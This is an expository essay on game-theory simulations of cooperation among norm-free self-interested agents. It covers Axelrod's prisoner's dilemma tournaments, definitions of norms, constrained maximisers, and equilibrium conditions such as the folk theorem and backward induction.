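# Using purely self-interested agents without norms to study cooperation in simulations

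## The question and Axelrod's computer tournaments

Researchers who study cooperation with computer simulations often test whether norm-free agents come to cooperate. Such an agent's own payoff alone drives or selects its choices, and it gives no weight to any rule for its own sake. A norm is roughly a pattern of conduct that members of a group usually follow and often punish others for breaking. People have internalised a norm when they follow or enforce it partly for its own sake, as when a traveller leaves a tip in a restaurant far from home. If norm-free agents still cooperate, this raises the question of whether cooperation needs internalised norms.

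Social theorists ask whether self-interested agents can cooperate without norms because they want to explain how human order arises and lasts. Thomas Hobbes argued in 1651 that without a government, selfish individuals would compete too ruthlessly to cooperate. Others have answered that people restrain themselves because they absorb their society's norms. A simulation of norm-free agents leaves out both government and internalized norms, so any cooperation that appears must have another source. Engineers who design systems of independent software agents face a practical version of the question. Each agent may serve a different owner, and a designer who cannot count on the other agents' norms needs to know whether self-interest is enough to keep them cooperating.

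The best-known simulations of this kind are two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Axelrod (1992), in *Citation Classic Commentary*, traced the work to his concern with international politics and the risk of nuclear war. States, like the people in Hobbes's argument, have no government above them. Axelrod (1981), in *The Emergence of Cooperation among Egoists*, found the same problem in political philosophy and in economic and social exchange. In the fullest account, *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) deliberately assumed self-interest to examine the hard case in which concern for others is not enough to produce cooperation. This assumption did not exclude all concern for others, since a sister's self-interest could include some concern for her brother.

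### The prisoner's dilemma

In a social dilemma each participant does better by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. The prisoner's dilemma is the two-player case. Its name comes from a story about two accomplices whom the police question separately: each can gain a lighter sentence by confessing, but both fare worse if both confess than if both keep silent. In the general form each player either cooperates or defects, without knowing what the other will do. Axelrod used these payoffs, with the row player's points first:

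| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player earns 5 points by defecting against a cooperator and 3 by cooperating with one. Defecting against a defector earns 1 point, and cooperating with one earns nothing. A player who cares only about points therefore defects whatever the other does, so two such players earn 1 point each when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating.

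Four letters stand for the payoffs: T for the temptation to defect (5), R for the reward of mutual cooperation (3), P for the punishment of mutual defection (1) and S for the "sucker's payoff" of a lone cooperator (0). Any four numbers make a prisoner's dilemma if they satisfy two inequalities:

- T > R > P > S
- R > (T + S)/2

The first inequality creates the conflict between individual and joint interest. The second prevents the players from escaping that conflict by taking turns exploiting each other. With Axelrod's numbers, turn-taking would give each player an average of 2.5 points a round, less than the 3 points they would get from steady cooperation.

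Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the game when the players meet once. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. If both defect, a player who switches to cooperation drops from 1 point to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because a player who switches to defection rises from 3 points to 5.

### Repetition, strategies and selection

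Repetition can change the outcome, but not if the number of rounds is fixed and known to players who reason perfectly about their own gain. They will defect in the last round because the other player cannot respond afterward. Knowing this, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This reasoning fails if the players never know which round is the last. The chance that the game continues for another round is called the continuation probability.

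In a repeated game, a strategy is a complete rule that specifies what an agent does after every possible history of play. "Always defect" is one strategy. Another is tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Axelrod proved that when the future matters enough, no strategy is best against all others. The best reply to a player who always defects is to defect throughout, while the best reply to one who cooperates until the first defection and never again is to cooperate throughout.

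Whether cooperation is the best strategy depends on how likely the game is to continue. Suppose the continuation probability is 0.9 and the other player uses tit for tat. A player who always cooperates can expect 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 points. One who always defects gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 14. Alternating between defection and cooperation yields about 26.3. Cooperation scores highest, and two players who both use tit for tat are in equilibrium. At a continuation probability of 0.3, steady cooperation yields only 4.3 points, compared with 5.4 for constant defection and 5.5 for alternation. With these payoffs, steady cooperation scores highest against tit for tat when the continuation probability is above two-thirds.

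Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, however likely another round is. Repeated games usually have many equilibria, a result generalized in the folk theorem. Self-interest can therefore sustain cooperation but does not guarantee it. To predict which pattern will appear, a researcher needs an account of how agents arrive at their strategies.

Simulation by selection provides one such account. The researcher lets a population of strategies play, then gives the higher-scoring ones more copies in the next generation. If two strategies start with equal shares and one scores twice as much as the other, their shares become two-thirds and one-third. No agent has to calculate or even have a goal. Selection can represent biological reproduction, or people who imitate their successful neighbours or drop habits that served them badly.

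### The two tournaments

Axelrod ran his first tournament to find practical advice on playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma well, and *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) presented the results as a primer. He recruited entrants mainly from among experts in game theory. Each wrote a program that chose whether to cooperate or defect based on the game so far. Axelrod turned to the question about egoists afterwards, when tit for tat's success led him to ask how far cooperation based on reciprocity could spread.

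The fourteen entries came from psychology, economics, political science, mathematics and sociology. Axelrod added a program called RANDOM, which cooperated at random half the time. In a round robin, each entry played every other entry, a copy of itself and RANDOM. Each game lasted exactly 200 moves, and Axelrod ran the tournament five times to get more stable scores. A player would have earned 600 points in a game if both players always cooperated, and 200 if both always defected.

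Tit for tat, the simplest program in the field, won with an average of 504 points. The psychologist Anatol Rapoport had submitted it. Axelrod found that being "nice", which meant never defecting first except perhaps in the last few moves, was the single property that separated the high scores from the low ones. The top eight entries were all nice and averaged between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the others averaged 401. Nice programs earned about 600 points whenever they met each other, and there were enough of them to raise one another's averages.

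A game between tit for tat and an entry called JOSS shows how unprovoked defection could lower both players' scores. JOSS played like tit for tat, except that it defected one time in ten after the other player had cooperated. It first did this on the sixth move. Tit for tat defected in reply, JOSS defected in turn, and the two programs kept alternating defections. After JOSS made a second unprovoked defection on move 25, both programs defected for the rest of the game. JOSS finished slightly ahead, by 241 points to 236, but both scores were far below 600.

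Axelrod also identified programs that would have beaten tit for tat if anyone had entered them. One was tit for two tats, which defects only after the other player defects twice in a row. Axelrod had sent it to the contestants as an example of how to write an entry. Most entrants had looked for an advantage in being harsher than tit for tat, but in that field a more lenient program would have scored higher.

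For the second tournament, Axelrod sent the entrants a full analysis of the first and advertised in magazines for users of small computers. He received 62 entries from six countries, and RANDOM brought the field to 63. The entrants ranged from a ten-year-old hobbyist to professors of physics and evolutionary biology. This time the players did not know how long a game would last. They were told that it had a 0.00346 chance of ending after each move. In practice, Axelrod drew five lengths in advance (63, 77, 151, 156 and 308 moves) and used the same five for every pair.

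Anyone could have submitted tit for tat, but only Rapoport did, and it won again. It scored 434.73 points, narrowly ahead of the runner-up's 433.88, where full cooperation would have earned 453. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) reran the surviving programs in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* and also found that tit for tat came first overall. In the original results, all but one of the top fifteen programs were nice, and only one of the bottom fifteen was.

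In the second tournament, niceness alone was no longer enough to do well. Some entrants had concluded from the first tournament that they should be nice and forgiving, while others had decided to exploit people who drew that lesson. A program called TESTER defected on the first move. If the other player ever defected, TESTER cooperated once and then played tit for tat; otherwise it soon began to defect every other move. Tit for two tats never responded to these isolated defections and finished twenty-fourth. TESTER finished forty-sixth because it lost too much against programs that did retaliate. The entrants as a group had still learned from the first tournament, and the average score rose from 2.10 points a move to 2.60.

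Axelrod then asked what would happen if successful entries became more numerous. All the programs from the second tournament started with equal shares of a simulated population. In each generation, a program's new share was proportional to its old share times its average score against the current population. By the fiftieth generation, the programs from the bottom third of the ranking had almost vanished.

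Removing weak programs changed what it took to succeed. HARRINGTON, the only program in the top fifteen that was not nice, grew for about two hundred generations by exploiting low-ranking programs. As those programs died out, it lost its source of points, and it was extinct by the thousandth generation. Tit for tat held first place throughout and was still growing faster than any other program after a thousand generations. Axelrod called this an ecological simulation rather than an evolutionary one because no mutation brought in new strategies, so selection could only change the shares of the 63 programs already present.

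### Axelrod's conclusions

Axelrod credited the success of tit for tat to four properties. It was nice, so it started no unnecessary conflicts. It was retaliatory, answering a defection with an immediate defection, which discouraged further attempts. It was forgiving, since after one such reply it cooperated again as soon as the other player did. It was clear, so other players could recognise the pattern and see that cooperation was the best response. Knight and colleagues count a fifth property in Axelrod's account, that tit for tat was not envious. It never outscored its opponent in any single game, because it never defected more often than the other player, but it won the tournaments by helping to produce games in which both sides scored well.

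Axelrod concluded more broadly that reciprocity can support cooperation even among egoists when two players are likely enough to meet again, because each then has something to lose by defecting. He called this prospect of future meetings the shadow of the future. His example was the trenches of the First World War, where opposing soldiers often refrained from shooting to kill as long as the other side did the same. The same small units faced each other for long periods, so either side could retaliate if the other shot to kill.

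Cooperation also needs a way to start. A lone tit-for-tat player among constant defectors loses a little in every game, but a small cluster can overcome this. At a continuation probability of 0.9, a tit-for-tat player expects 30 points from a game with another and 9 from a game with a constant defector, while defectors expect 10 from each other. Tit-for-tat players therefore do better than defectors once slightly under 5 percent of their games are with one another. Axelrod concluded that cooperation could start, spread and last without altruism, trust, rational calculation or a central authority, although players had to recognise each other and remember at least the last move.

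### A modest and a strong reading

These results support the modest claim that agents without norms can cooperate under some conditions. One well-understood model is enough to establish this. Axelrod (2000), in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, likewise described simulation as an existence proof that certain results can follow from given assumptions.

On the strong reading, internalised norms are unnecessary for cooperation in real societies. This claim about people needs evidence that their encounters meet the model's conditions and that self-interest is in fact enough to keep them cooperating. It is easy to move from the other reading to this one, and Axelrod's 1984 book comes close to doing so when it discusses the United States Senate. Early observers of Washington described deceit and treachery, but by the twentieth century senators routinely returned one another's favours. Axelrod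 called this a norm of reciprocity and explained it by the interests of individual senators, without needing to suppose that they had become more honest or public-spirited. On that account, senators follow the norm because they will want more favours, and they need not have internalised it.

Even so, Axelrod did not argue that societies could do without internalised norms. The same book advises reformers to teach people to care about one another, because a society that does so will find cooperation easier. In the 2000 essay, Axelrod named the internalisation of social norms as a support for cooperation, in addition to reciprocity and the shadow of the future.

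## Specifying an agent with no norms and only its own interest

To study whether cooperation needs internalised norms, researchers have to build agents that have none. They usually make the agents "self-interested", but that word can describe an agent's payoffs, its decision rule, or the process that selects or trains the rule. An agent can be self-interested in one of these senses and not in the others.

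### Payoffs, decision rules and selection

Every program in Axelrod's tournaments was self-interested in the sense that its score counted only its own points. This would also have been true of a program that always cooperated, so the scoring doesn't explain why a program makes its moves. A tournament entry doesn't need to have preferences, and the rules of tit for tat, for example, don't refer to points.

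A utility maximiser has preferences over the possible outcomes and picks the action with the highest expected utility. Its preferences are self-regarding if other people's outcomes and conduct matter to it only as far as they affect its own payoff. Against tit for tat, such an agent cooperates steadily only if the game is likely enough to continue, whereas tit for tat itself opens with cooperation however soon the game may end.

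An evolved strategy has no preferences, but selection tends to favour the strategies that a payoff maximiser would have picked. Axelrod (1986), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms*, relied on this principle to avoid assuming that players are rational. Evolved strategies resemble those of a payoff maximiser only in situations that the population has encountered. For example, if no game in the simulation has a recognisable last round, selection cannot favour strategies that defect in one.

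What the payoff includes also matters. In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri distinguished self-interest from the desire for material gain. A self-interested person may want power, recognition or the pleasant feeling of having been kind. Bicchieri ranked the four outcomes of a single prisoner's dilemma as people with different motives would. In the table, the first letter is the person's own move and the second is the other player's (C for cooperate, D for defect).

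| Motive | Outcomes from best to worst |
|---|---|
| Narrow self-interest | DC, CC, DD, CD |
| Benevolence | CC, DD, CD, DC |
| Pure altruism toward a selfish partner | CD, CC, DD, DC |
| Following a norm of cooperation | CC, DD, DC, CD |

The benevolent person can count as self-interested in Bicchieri's sense, because the reward is a feeling of their own. A simulation of norm-free agents needs the narrow version, material self-interest. If payoffs include good feelings, agents may cooperate in a single game and still be "self-interested", so their cooperation is not evidence about whether material self-interest is enough.

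### Three ways to define a norm

Axelrod observed that most definitions of a norm are based on expectations, values or behaviour, and he chose behaviour as the most important for many purposes. If a norm is conduct that people usually follow and often punish others for not following, it can exist to a greater or lesser degree, so a simulation can track its growth and decay.

Bicchieri objected that behaviour alone cannot distinguish a shared standard of fairness from the habit of brushing one's teeth. Axelrod's reference to punishment excludes tooth-brushing, but a definition based on behaviour and punishment can still miss a norm. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull described the Ik, a starving group of hunter-gatherers, as trying hard to avoid owing favours. They mended leaking roofs at night so nobody could offer help, and they hunted in secret so they would not have to share. An observer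 would have seen little reciprocity and little punishment for refusing it, yet a norm of reciprocity explains why they hid.

Bicchieri defined a social norm as a rule that enough people in a population know and prefer to follow on two conditions. They expect enough others to follow it (an empirical expectation), and they believe that enough others expect them to follow it and may punish those who don't (a normative expectation). Someone who would follow the rule regardless of what others did or expected has a personal or moral norm instead. The preference is essential to the definition because expectations can be a poor guide to what people do. Every landlord interviewed in Oregon in the early 1970s was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would be.

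Definitions based on values start from what people consider right. The sociologist Talcott Parsons held that people absorb norms in childhood and afterwards feel them as personal needs (recounted in Kish Bar-On and Lamm, 2023, *The interplay of social identity and norm psychology in the evolution of human groups*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* defines norms more broadly, as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden. Under this definition, regular behaviour and social sanctions are the usual signs of a norm.

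The definition of a norm can settle whether a simulation can contain norms before anyone runs it. If every program in a population plays tit for tat, they all cooperate and each would answer a defection with a defection, so the population has a norm on Axelrod's definition. On Bicchieri's definition it has none and could never acquire one, because the programs value nothing and hold no beliefs about what others expect of them. Two researchers could therefore run the same code, and one could report that norms had emerged among selfish agents while the other reported that selfish agents had cooperated without norms. In *Modelling social norms*, Gavrilets, Tverskoi and Sánchez (2024) note a related limit of evolutionary game theory, whose pre-programmed strategies capture what people usually do much better than what they think others ought to do.

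If a study uses the behavioural definition, it is useful to ask whether the agents need to have internalised the norm. Answering this requires reading the code carefully, because designers often write norms into agents directly. Balke, Cranefield and colleagues call this off-line design in *Simulation and NorMAS*, and give the example of agents with a fixed tendency to drive on the left or the right. Such a norm may not be labelled in the code. In *A Review of Norms and Normative Multiagent Systems*, Mahmoud, Ahmad and colleagues (2014) describe programs that state obligations explicitly in a formal logic and others in which the norm is only implicit in a list of conditions and actions.

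An agent set to be "selfish" may still have norms. In BOID, a design that Mahmoud and colleagues review, an agent has separate components for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, and its type depends on which components override which. If desires override obligations, the obligations can still guide the agent when the two do not conflict, so a norm-free agent would need to have no obligations at all.

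### Internalisation as a weight

Kish Bar-On and Lamm describe internalised norms as goals in themselves, or as part of a person's utility function, that motivate action regardless of other payoffs and sanctions. A simple formula expresses this:

U = π + wN

Here U is the agent's utility, π is its material payoff, and N is 1 if the action follows the norm and 0 if it does not. The weight w measures how much the agent cares about following the norm for its own sake. A norm-free agent has w = 0.

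With Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a weight above 2 makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does. Oddly, an agent with a weight between 1 and 2 cooperates with defectors but defects against cooperators. Defecting gains it 2 points against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector, while N rewards cooperation equally in both cases. If N is 1 only when both players cooperate, an agent with a weight above 2 cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors.

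Bicchieri built this kind of conditionality into a more general formula. When one player breaks a norm, each player's utility falls by k, that player's sensitivity to the norm, times the largest material loss the violation causes anyone other than the violator. In Axelrod's version of the game, a cooperator loses 3 points when the other player defects, so the defector's utility becomes 5 − 3k and the cooperator's becomes 0 − 3k. Mutual cooperation is still worth 3, and mutual defection is still worth 1 because the norm requires cooperation only toward a cooperator.

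When k exceeds two-thirds for both players, each gains more utility by cooperating with a cooperator than by exploiting one. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are then both equilibria, even in a single game, and a player's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. With k = 1, cooperating has the higher expected utility only if the player thinks the other is more than 80 percent likely to cooperate. Because k represents both a dislike of being exploited and a dislike of exploiting others, setting it to zero removes resentment as well as guilt.

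Breaking a norm can harm even an agent that has not internalised it. Gavrilets and colleagues present an early model by the economist George Akerlof in which a violator who believes in the norm suffers psychological discomfort, and every violator loses reputation in proportion to the norm's support. Suppose that breaking the norm gains 2 points, the discomfort subtracts 1.5, and the loss of reputation subtracts 3 times the share of the population that supports the norm. Believers then obey once more than a sixth of the population supports the norm, and non-believers obey once more than two-thirds does. A norm-free version of the model has to drop the discomfort, but it can keep the loss of reputation if a bad reputation later lowers the agent's material payoff.

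These formulas work only if the researcher fixes the material payoffs independently of what the agents choose. Economists often define preferences as whatever a person's choices reveal. If π were defined this way, it would already include every reason for a choice, so w would not measure anything additional.

In Axelrod's 1986 simulation, the norms game, an agent gains 3 points by defecting and loses 2 by punishing a defector. He considered a norm internalised when defecting becomes so painful that its gain turns negative, or when punishing becomes a gain. In the formula, this requires a weight above 3 on obeying the norm or above 2 on enforcing it. An agent with a weight of 1 on obeying does not meet this standard because it still gains by defecting, but it already cares about the norm. Axelrod thought it rare for everyone in a group to internalise a norm so strongly. Even a norm that most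 people obeyed willingly could collapse if nobody had a reason to punish the rest. A norm-free agent therefore needs zero weight on both obeying and enforcing norms.

Kish Bar-On and Lamm contrast internalisation with social identity theory, which holds that people follow a group's norms to confirm that they belong to it. People can change norms quickly when they change groups. A modeller could represent this by putting the weight on matching the current group rather than on following any particular rule. An agent that gives up points to fit in, and never earns them back, is not norm-free, even though it has no lasting commitment to any one norm.

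### Hard cases

#### Tit for tat

In the first tournament, two copies of tit for tat cooperated on the last move, where a payoff maximiser facing tit for tat would have defected to earn 5 points instead of 3. A person who cooperated there might have internalised reciprocity, but tit for tat has no utility function, so the weight it places on reciprocity is undefined. It is norm-free only in the sense that payoffs determined its success after it entered the pool. It was in the pool because Rapoport, who already knew how people return favours and injuries, submitted it. The tournaments therefore cannot show that selection would have created reciprocity in a pool that lacked it.

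#### An inbuilt tendency to punish

In Axelrod's norms game, each agent inherits a level of vengefulness, which is the probability that it will punish a defection it sees. The agent does not consider how punishing will affect its own score. If the researcher fixed vengefulness above zero, agents would keep enforcing a rule however much it lowered their scores, so they would not be norm-free. Axelrod instead let the level change from one generation to the next according to the agents' scores. Punishment could then die out if punishers scored worse, so the agents were norm-free as far as selection was concerned. The design still included a judgement that defection is wrong, because agents could punish defection but not cooperation.

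#### The constrained maximiser

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to derive moral restraint from self-interest in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). According to MacIntosh's summary in *Two Gauthiers?*, he argued that it is rational to acquire a disposition to act morally toward others who share it, because no other disposition a person could practically adopt yields more utility in dealing with them. It is then rational to act on the disposition. Gauthier called a person with this disposition a constrained maximiser, who cooperates in a single prisoner's dilemma if the other player would too, and otherwise defects. A straightforward maximiser takes the best payoff available at each choice.

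The argument depends on players recognising each other's dispositions. If recognition is perfect, two constrained maximisers earn 3 points each with Axelrod's payoffs, while every other pairing earns each player 1. Gauthier assumed only that people are "translucent", meaning that others can read them better than chance but not perfectly. Suppose half the population are constrained maximisers, and two of them defect whenever they fail to recognise each other. Constrained maximisers then do better than straightforward maximisers only if they recognise each other more than 2.5 times as often as a straightforward maximiser fools one of them. If they make up a tenth of the population, the ratio has to be above 6.5.

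Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argued that Gauthier's case works only for a single rational actor who enters a population of simple rule-followers, and fails if everyone chooses a disposition strategically. Perfect transparency also raises a logical problem. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, one player intends to do the same as the other, while the other intends to do the opposite, so they cannot both succeed. *Rationality, Transparency, and Evolutionary Selection* also finds complete transparency inconsistent, but offers a model of partial transparency that avoids the contradiction and still produces conditional cooperation.

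The philosopher Peter Danielson implemented the idea as computer programs that could read and run one another. Some pairs of programs loop endlessly and never make a move, but Danielson wrote a working approximation of the constrained maximiser. It cooperates with copies of itself and with unconditional cooperators, and it defects against unconditional defectors. A second program, the reciprocal cooperator, cooperates only if the other player would answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. It therefore exploits unconditional cooperators, earning 5 points where the constrained maximiser earns 3.

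Danielson, in *Artificial Morality*, called these programs moral robots and reported that they did better than amoral competitors. A researcher judging only by why the programs are chosen could call them self-interested, since they are chosen for the payoffs they earn. But when a constrained maximiser meets a cooperator, it gives up 2 points that it could have gained by exploiting it. Its decision rule contains a norm, even if adopting the rule is in the agent's interest. A researcher who used such programs as norm-free agents would be assuming much of what the study is meant to test.

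#### A shared convention

People can follow a convention out of self-interest alone, even though the convention can look like an internalised norm. The philosopher David Lewis, whose account Bicchieri discusses, defined conventions as equilibria of coordination games, in which everyone does better by matching the others and there is more than one way to match. For example, traders on a stock exchange use hand signals because they could not otherwise make themselves understood. Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish such conventions from "essential" norms, such as not littering, which require people to give something up for everyone's benefit.

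The distinction between self-interest and norms is less clear in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. When another round is likely enough, two players who use tit for tat are in equilibrium, and so are two who always defect. Given only these two strategies, each player does best by matching the other, so the repeated game is a coordination game. Agents who give norms zero weight will therefore use tit for tat if they expect others to use it. This is a norm by Axelrod's definition, because the players respond to any departure by defecting. It is not a "social norm" in Bicchieri's sense, because she reserves that term for rules that turn a game of conflicting interests into a coordination game, and repetition has already done that here.

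Norm-free agents can follow a convention, but their payoffs do not explain how they came to share it. Lewis explained this by precedent, and the economist Thomas Schelling explained it by options that stand out as obvious. In a simulation, the shared expectation may come from the strategies the researcher put into the starting population.

### A check for hidden norms

A researcher can test an agent for hidden norms by giving it an encounter with a stranger in which it knows that no later round will follow and nobody else will learn what it did. An agent that gives norms no weight should defect. Bicchieri's account of why people obey norms supports this test. Some people obey because they fear sanctions or want to please, and both motives weaken when nobody can trace an act to them. People who accept others' expectations as reasonable still have a motive to obey when they are anonymous.

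An agent that defects may still have a norm, because someone who follows a norm only when others do will also defect if they expect the stranger to. The researcher can rule this out by having the stranger move first and cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this form of the game to David Hume's example of two farmers whose corn ripens on different days. The farmer who has already received help gains nothing by returning it. With Axelrod's payoffs, a norm-free agent moving second defects and gets 5 points instead of the 3 it would get by cooperating, while a person with Bicchieri's kind of norm cooperates if k is above two-thirds. The constrained maximiser also cooperates. Danielson's reciprocal cooperator defects because the stranger's move no longer depends on its own, so the researcher would also have to test it with a partner that can read its program.

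An agent may cooperate in its final encounter without following a norm. Tit for tat, for example, cooperates with a stranger in a final encounter because it cannot detect that the encounter is the last. The researcher can add a signal that marks final encounters, let strategies respond to it, and run many more generations. Cooperation should then decline if it depended on agents being unable to detect the last encounter. If it persists although defectors earn more, the researcher may have built a norm into the design.

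An agent may also cooperate because it weighs other people's welfare. To separate benevolence from norm-following, Bicchieri suggested telling a player that the other player will have to make the opposite move to theirs. The player must then either exploit the other or be exploited. If the loss is small enough, a benevolent person will choose to be exploited, but someone who only follows a norm of cooperation has no reason to.

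The encounter should also let the agent punish others. An agent may defect whenever nobody is watching and still give up some of its own payoff to punish a stranger who does the same. If it does this when punishment cannot affect any later payoff, it has a norm of enforcement that a test of cooperation alone would not detect.

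## Working out what theory predicts before running the simulation

Without running a simulation, researchers can use a few lines of algebra to work out from the payoffs and the continuation probability whether cooperation can be an equilibrium among norm-free agents. If it can't, they learn nothing new from a simulation in which the agents end up defecting. A simulation is more useful when cooperation can be an equilibrium, because researchers still don't know whether the agents will reach it.

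### When cooperation is an equilibrium

Permanent retaliation is the strategy that cooperates until the other player's first defection and then defects for the rest of the game. Suppose both players use it, with Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and let δ stand for the continuation probability. A player who keeps cooperating expects 3/(1 − δ) points. One who defects gets 5 points at once, but can then do no better than 1 point a round, which adds δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

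3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

This simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. Below that value no strategy can sustain steady cooperation, because permanent retaliation is the harshest punishment for defection.

Tit for tat needs a higher continuation probability (δ) than permanent retaliation to sustain cooperation, because it lets a defector return to mutual cooperation. A player can defect once for 5 points, cooperate in the next round while tit for tat retaliates, and then resume mutual cooperation. Over those two rounds the player expects 5 + 0δ points, compared with 3 + 3δ from cooperating in both, so cooperation is at least as good when δ ≥ 2/3. At δ = 0.6, for example, steady cooperation is worth 7.5 points. Defecting once and then cooperating is worth 7.7 against tit for tat, but defecting against permanent retaliation is worth only 6.5.

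For any payoffs, permanent retaliation requires δ to be at least (T − R)/(T − P). Tit for tat requires δ to be at least both that value and (T − R)/(R − S). In the 2000 essay, Axelrod used the tit-for-tat condition to illustrate an advantage of proof over simulation, since a formula covers every combination of payoffs at once. For instance, raising the temptation payoff from 5 to 5.9 raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.59 for permanent retaliation, but from 0.67 to 0.97 for tit for tat. A researcher who tried only a few payoff values could easily miss this difference.

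The continuation probability that Axelrod announced for the second tournament, 0.99654, was far above both thresholds, one-half and two-thirds. According to the account Knight and colleagues quote, Axelrod chose it to give a median game length of 200 moves. The average is 289. Against tit for tat, a player could expect about 867 points from always cooperating and 293 from always defecting. At the two thresholds, games last an average of only two and three moves. The announced rules made cooperation easy to sustain, so success under them is weak evidence about people who expect to meet only a few times.

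These thresholds assume that each player already knows the other's strategy. In the tournaments nobody did, and permanent retaliation performed poorly. The economist James Friedman entered it in both, and it came seventh of 14 and then 52nd of 62, the worst result in the second tournament for any program that never defected first. Axelrod explained that the program could not announce its threat, so programs that tried an occasional defection triggered its retaliation, and both sides then scored badly.

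### The folk theorem

Self-interest can sustain other patterns of play besides steady cooperation. According to the folk theorem, any average payoffs that the players can produce in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can arise in equilibrium, provided that each player gets more than the payoff for mutual defection and the future matters enough. The proof uses the same threat as before, that if either player departs from the pattern, both defect from then on. A departure brings a single gain but lowers the player's average payoff in later rounds.

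The table gives some examples with Axelrod's payoffs, in average points per round.

| Pattern of play | First player | Second player | Equilibrium if the future matters enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| They take turns defecting alone | 2.5 | 2.5 | Yes |
| The first always cooperates, the second defects every other round | 1.5 | 4 | Yes |
| Both always defect | 1 | 1 | Yes |
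| The first always cooperates, the second always defects | 0 | 5 | No |

On a graph with each player's average payoff on its own axis, the possible payoffs fill a four-sided area with corners at (3, 3), (5, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 5). Under the folk theorem, any point in this area where both players average more than 1 point can be an equilibrium outcome. Constant defection, which gives (1, 1), is also an equilibrium.

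The third row describes exploitation, but the first player has no reason to refuse to cooperate, since that would bring 1 point a round instead of 1.5. Taking turns can also be an equilibrium when steady cooperation cannot, because it needs a continuation probability of only 1/4. If agents in a simulation cooperated half the time, the researcher therefore needs to check whether they took turns, whether one side exploited the other, or whether some pairs cooperated and others did not.

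*The Social Contract, the Game of Life and the Shadow of the Future* (Skyrms, 2022) traces the idea to a comment by the mathematician John Nash in the early 1950s. Friedman published a version in 1971, and Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved a stronger one in 1986. These versions assume that every player sees every move, though later work extends the result to players who see only an imperfect public signal of what others did. None of these results shows which equilibrium the players will reach.

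### Norms that choose an equilibrium

The game theorist Ken Binmore argued in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon* (2006) that fairness norms evolved to select one of the infinitely many efficient equilibria in the repeated "game of life" that our prehuman ancestors played. An equilibrium is efficient if no alternative would make one player better off without making another worse off.

A norm can lead self-interested players to cooperate simply by changing what they expect of each other. Suppose two players each choose between tit for tat and constant defection, with a continuation probability of 0.9. Tit for tat earns 30 points against itself and 9 against a defector, while constant defection earns 14 and 10. A player does better on average with tit for tat if the chance that the other player will use it is above 1/17, or about 6 percent. A known custom of returning favours could easily raise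 a player's estimate of that chance above 1/17. The custom doesn't change the payoffs, and players don't need to have internalised it, because they follow it to earn more points.

The same reasoning can explain why people treat a stranger well. In a 1998 review of Axelrod's *The Complexity of Cooperation*, Binmore described a society of three people in which two play the prisoner's dilemma each period while the third watches. Occasionally one dies and a newcomer replaces them. By custom everyone cooperates, and if someone doesn't, their next partner defects against them, whoever that partner is. An established member cooperates with a newcomer because the third person is watching and would punish a defection. Self-interest is enough to explain this behaviour, though an observer might attribute it to kindness or an internalised norm.

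This account still has to explain why a society would settle on a good equilibrium. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* summarises Binmore as answering that only equilibria last, that competition between groups and cultural transmission make efficient ones more common, and that fairness norms select among those that remain. A simulation of a single population has no competition between groups, so it may settle on constant defection without contradicting Binmore.

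Binmore's view also affects how to interpret a cooperative result. If agents keep cooperating because they expect others to follow a shared custom, they needed a norm, though not an internalised one. Binmore's argument covers only situations in which departing from the norm leaves an agent worse off later, so it gives a norm-free agent no reason to cooperate in a final, anonymous encounter.

### A known last round

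If the number of rounds is fixed and known, cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. In a game of 200 rounds, two tit-for-tat players earn 600 points each. A player who defects on the last move earns 602. If both plan to defect on the last move, each earns 598, but a player who starts one move earlier earns 600. Whenever both plan to start defecting on the same later move, either can gain 2 points by starting one move sooner. This process, called backward induction, ends only when both defect from the first move and earn 200 points each.

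The argument requires players who can count the rounds, follow a long chain of reasoning and care about every small gain. Skyrms describes several ways cooperation can survive when these conditions fail. A simple program can play tit for tat but may lack the memory to tell when it has reached the last round. Players may also settle for a strategy that is close enough to the best, since defecting on the last move of a 200-round game adds an average of only 0.01 points a round. Cooperation can also last a long time when players are unsure what kind of player they face.

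In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, at the RAND Corporation, had two people play a version of the prisoner's dilemma 100 times. Both cooperated in 60 rounds and both defected in only 14, which Flood took as evidence against Nash's theory. Nash replied that the 100 rounds were one long game, too long for the players to reason back from the end, and that cooperating until the other player defects, then defecting in every later round, was very nearly an equilibrium. He expected cooperation with "a little flurry of aggressiveness at the end."

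The last round also matters for interpreting Axelrod's ecological simulation, because its scores came from the second tournament, which used five fixed game lengths. Nachbar (1989) objected in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* that cooperation did well only because the set of strategies was restricted. A game of fixed length has no cooperative equilibrium when every strategy is available, but with only the submitted entries it had a range of equilibria with full cooperation and none with full defection.

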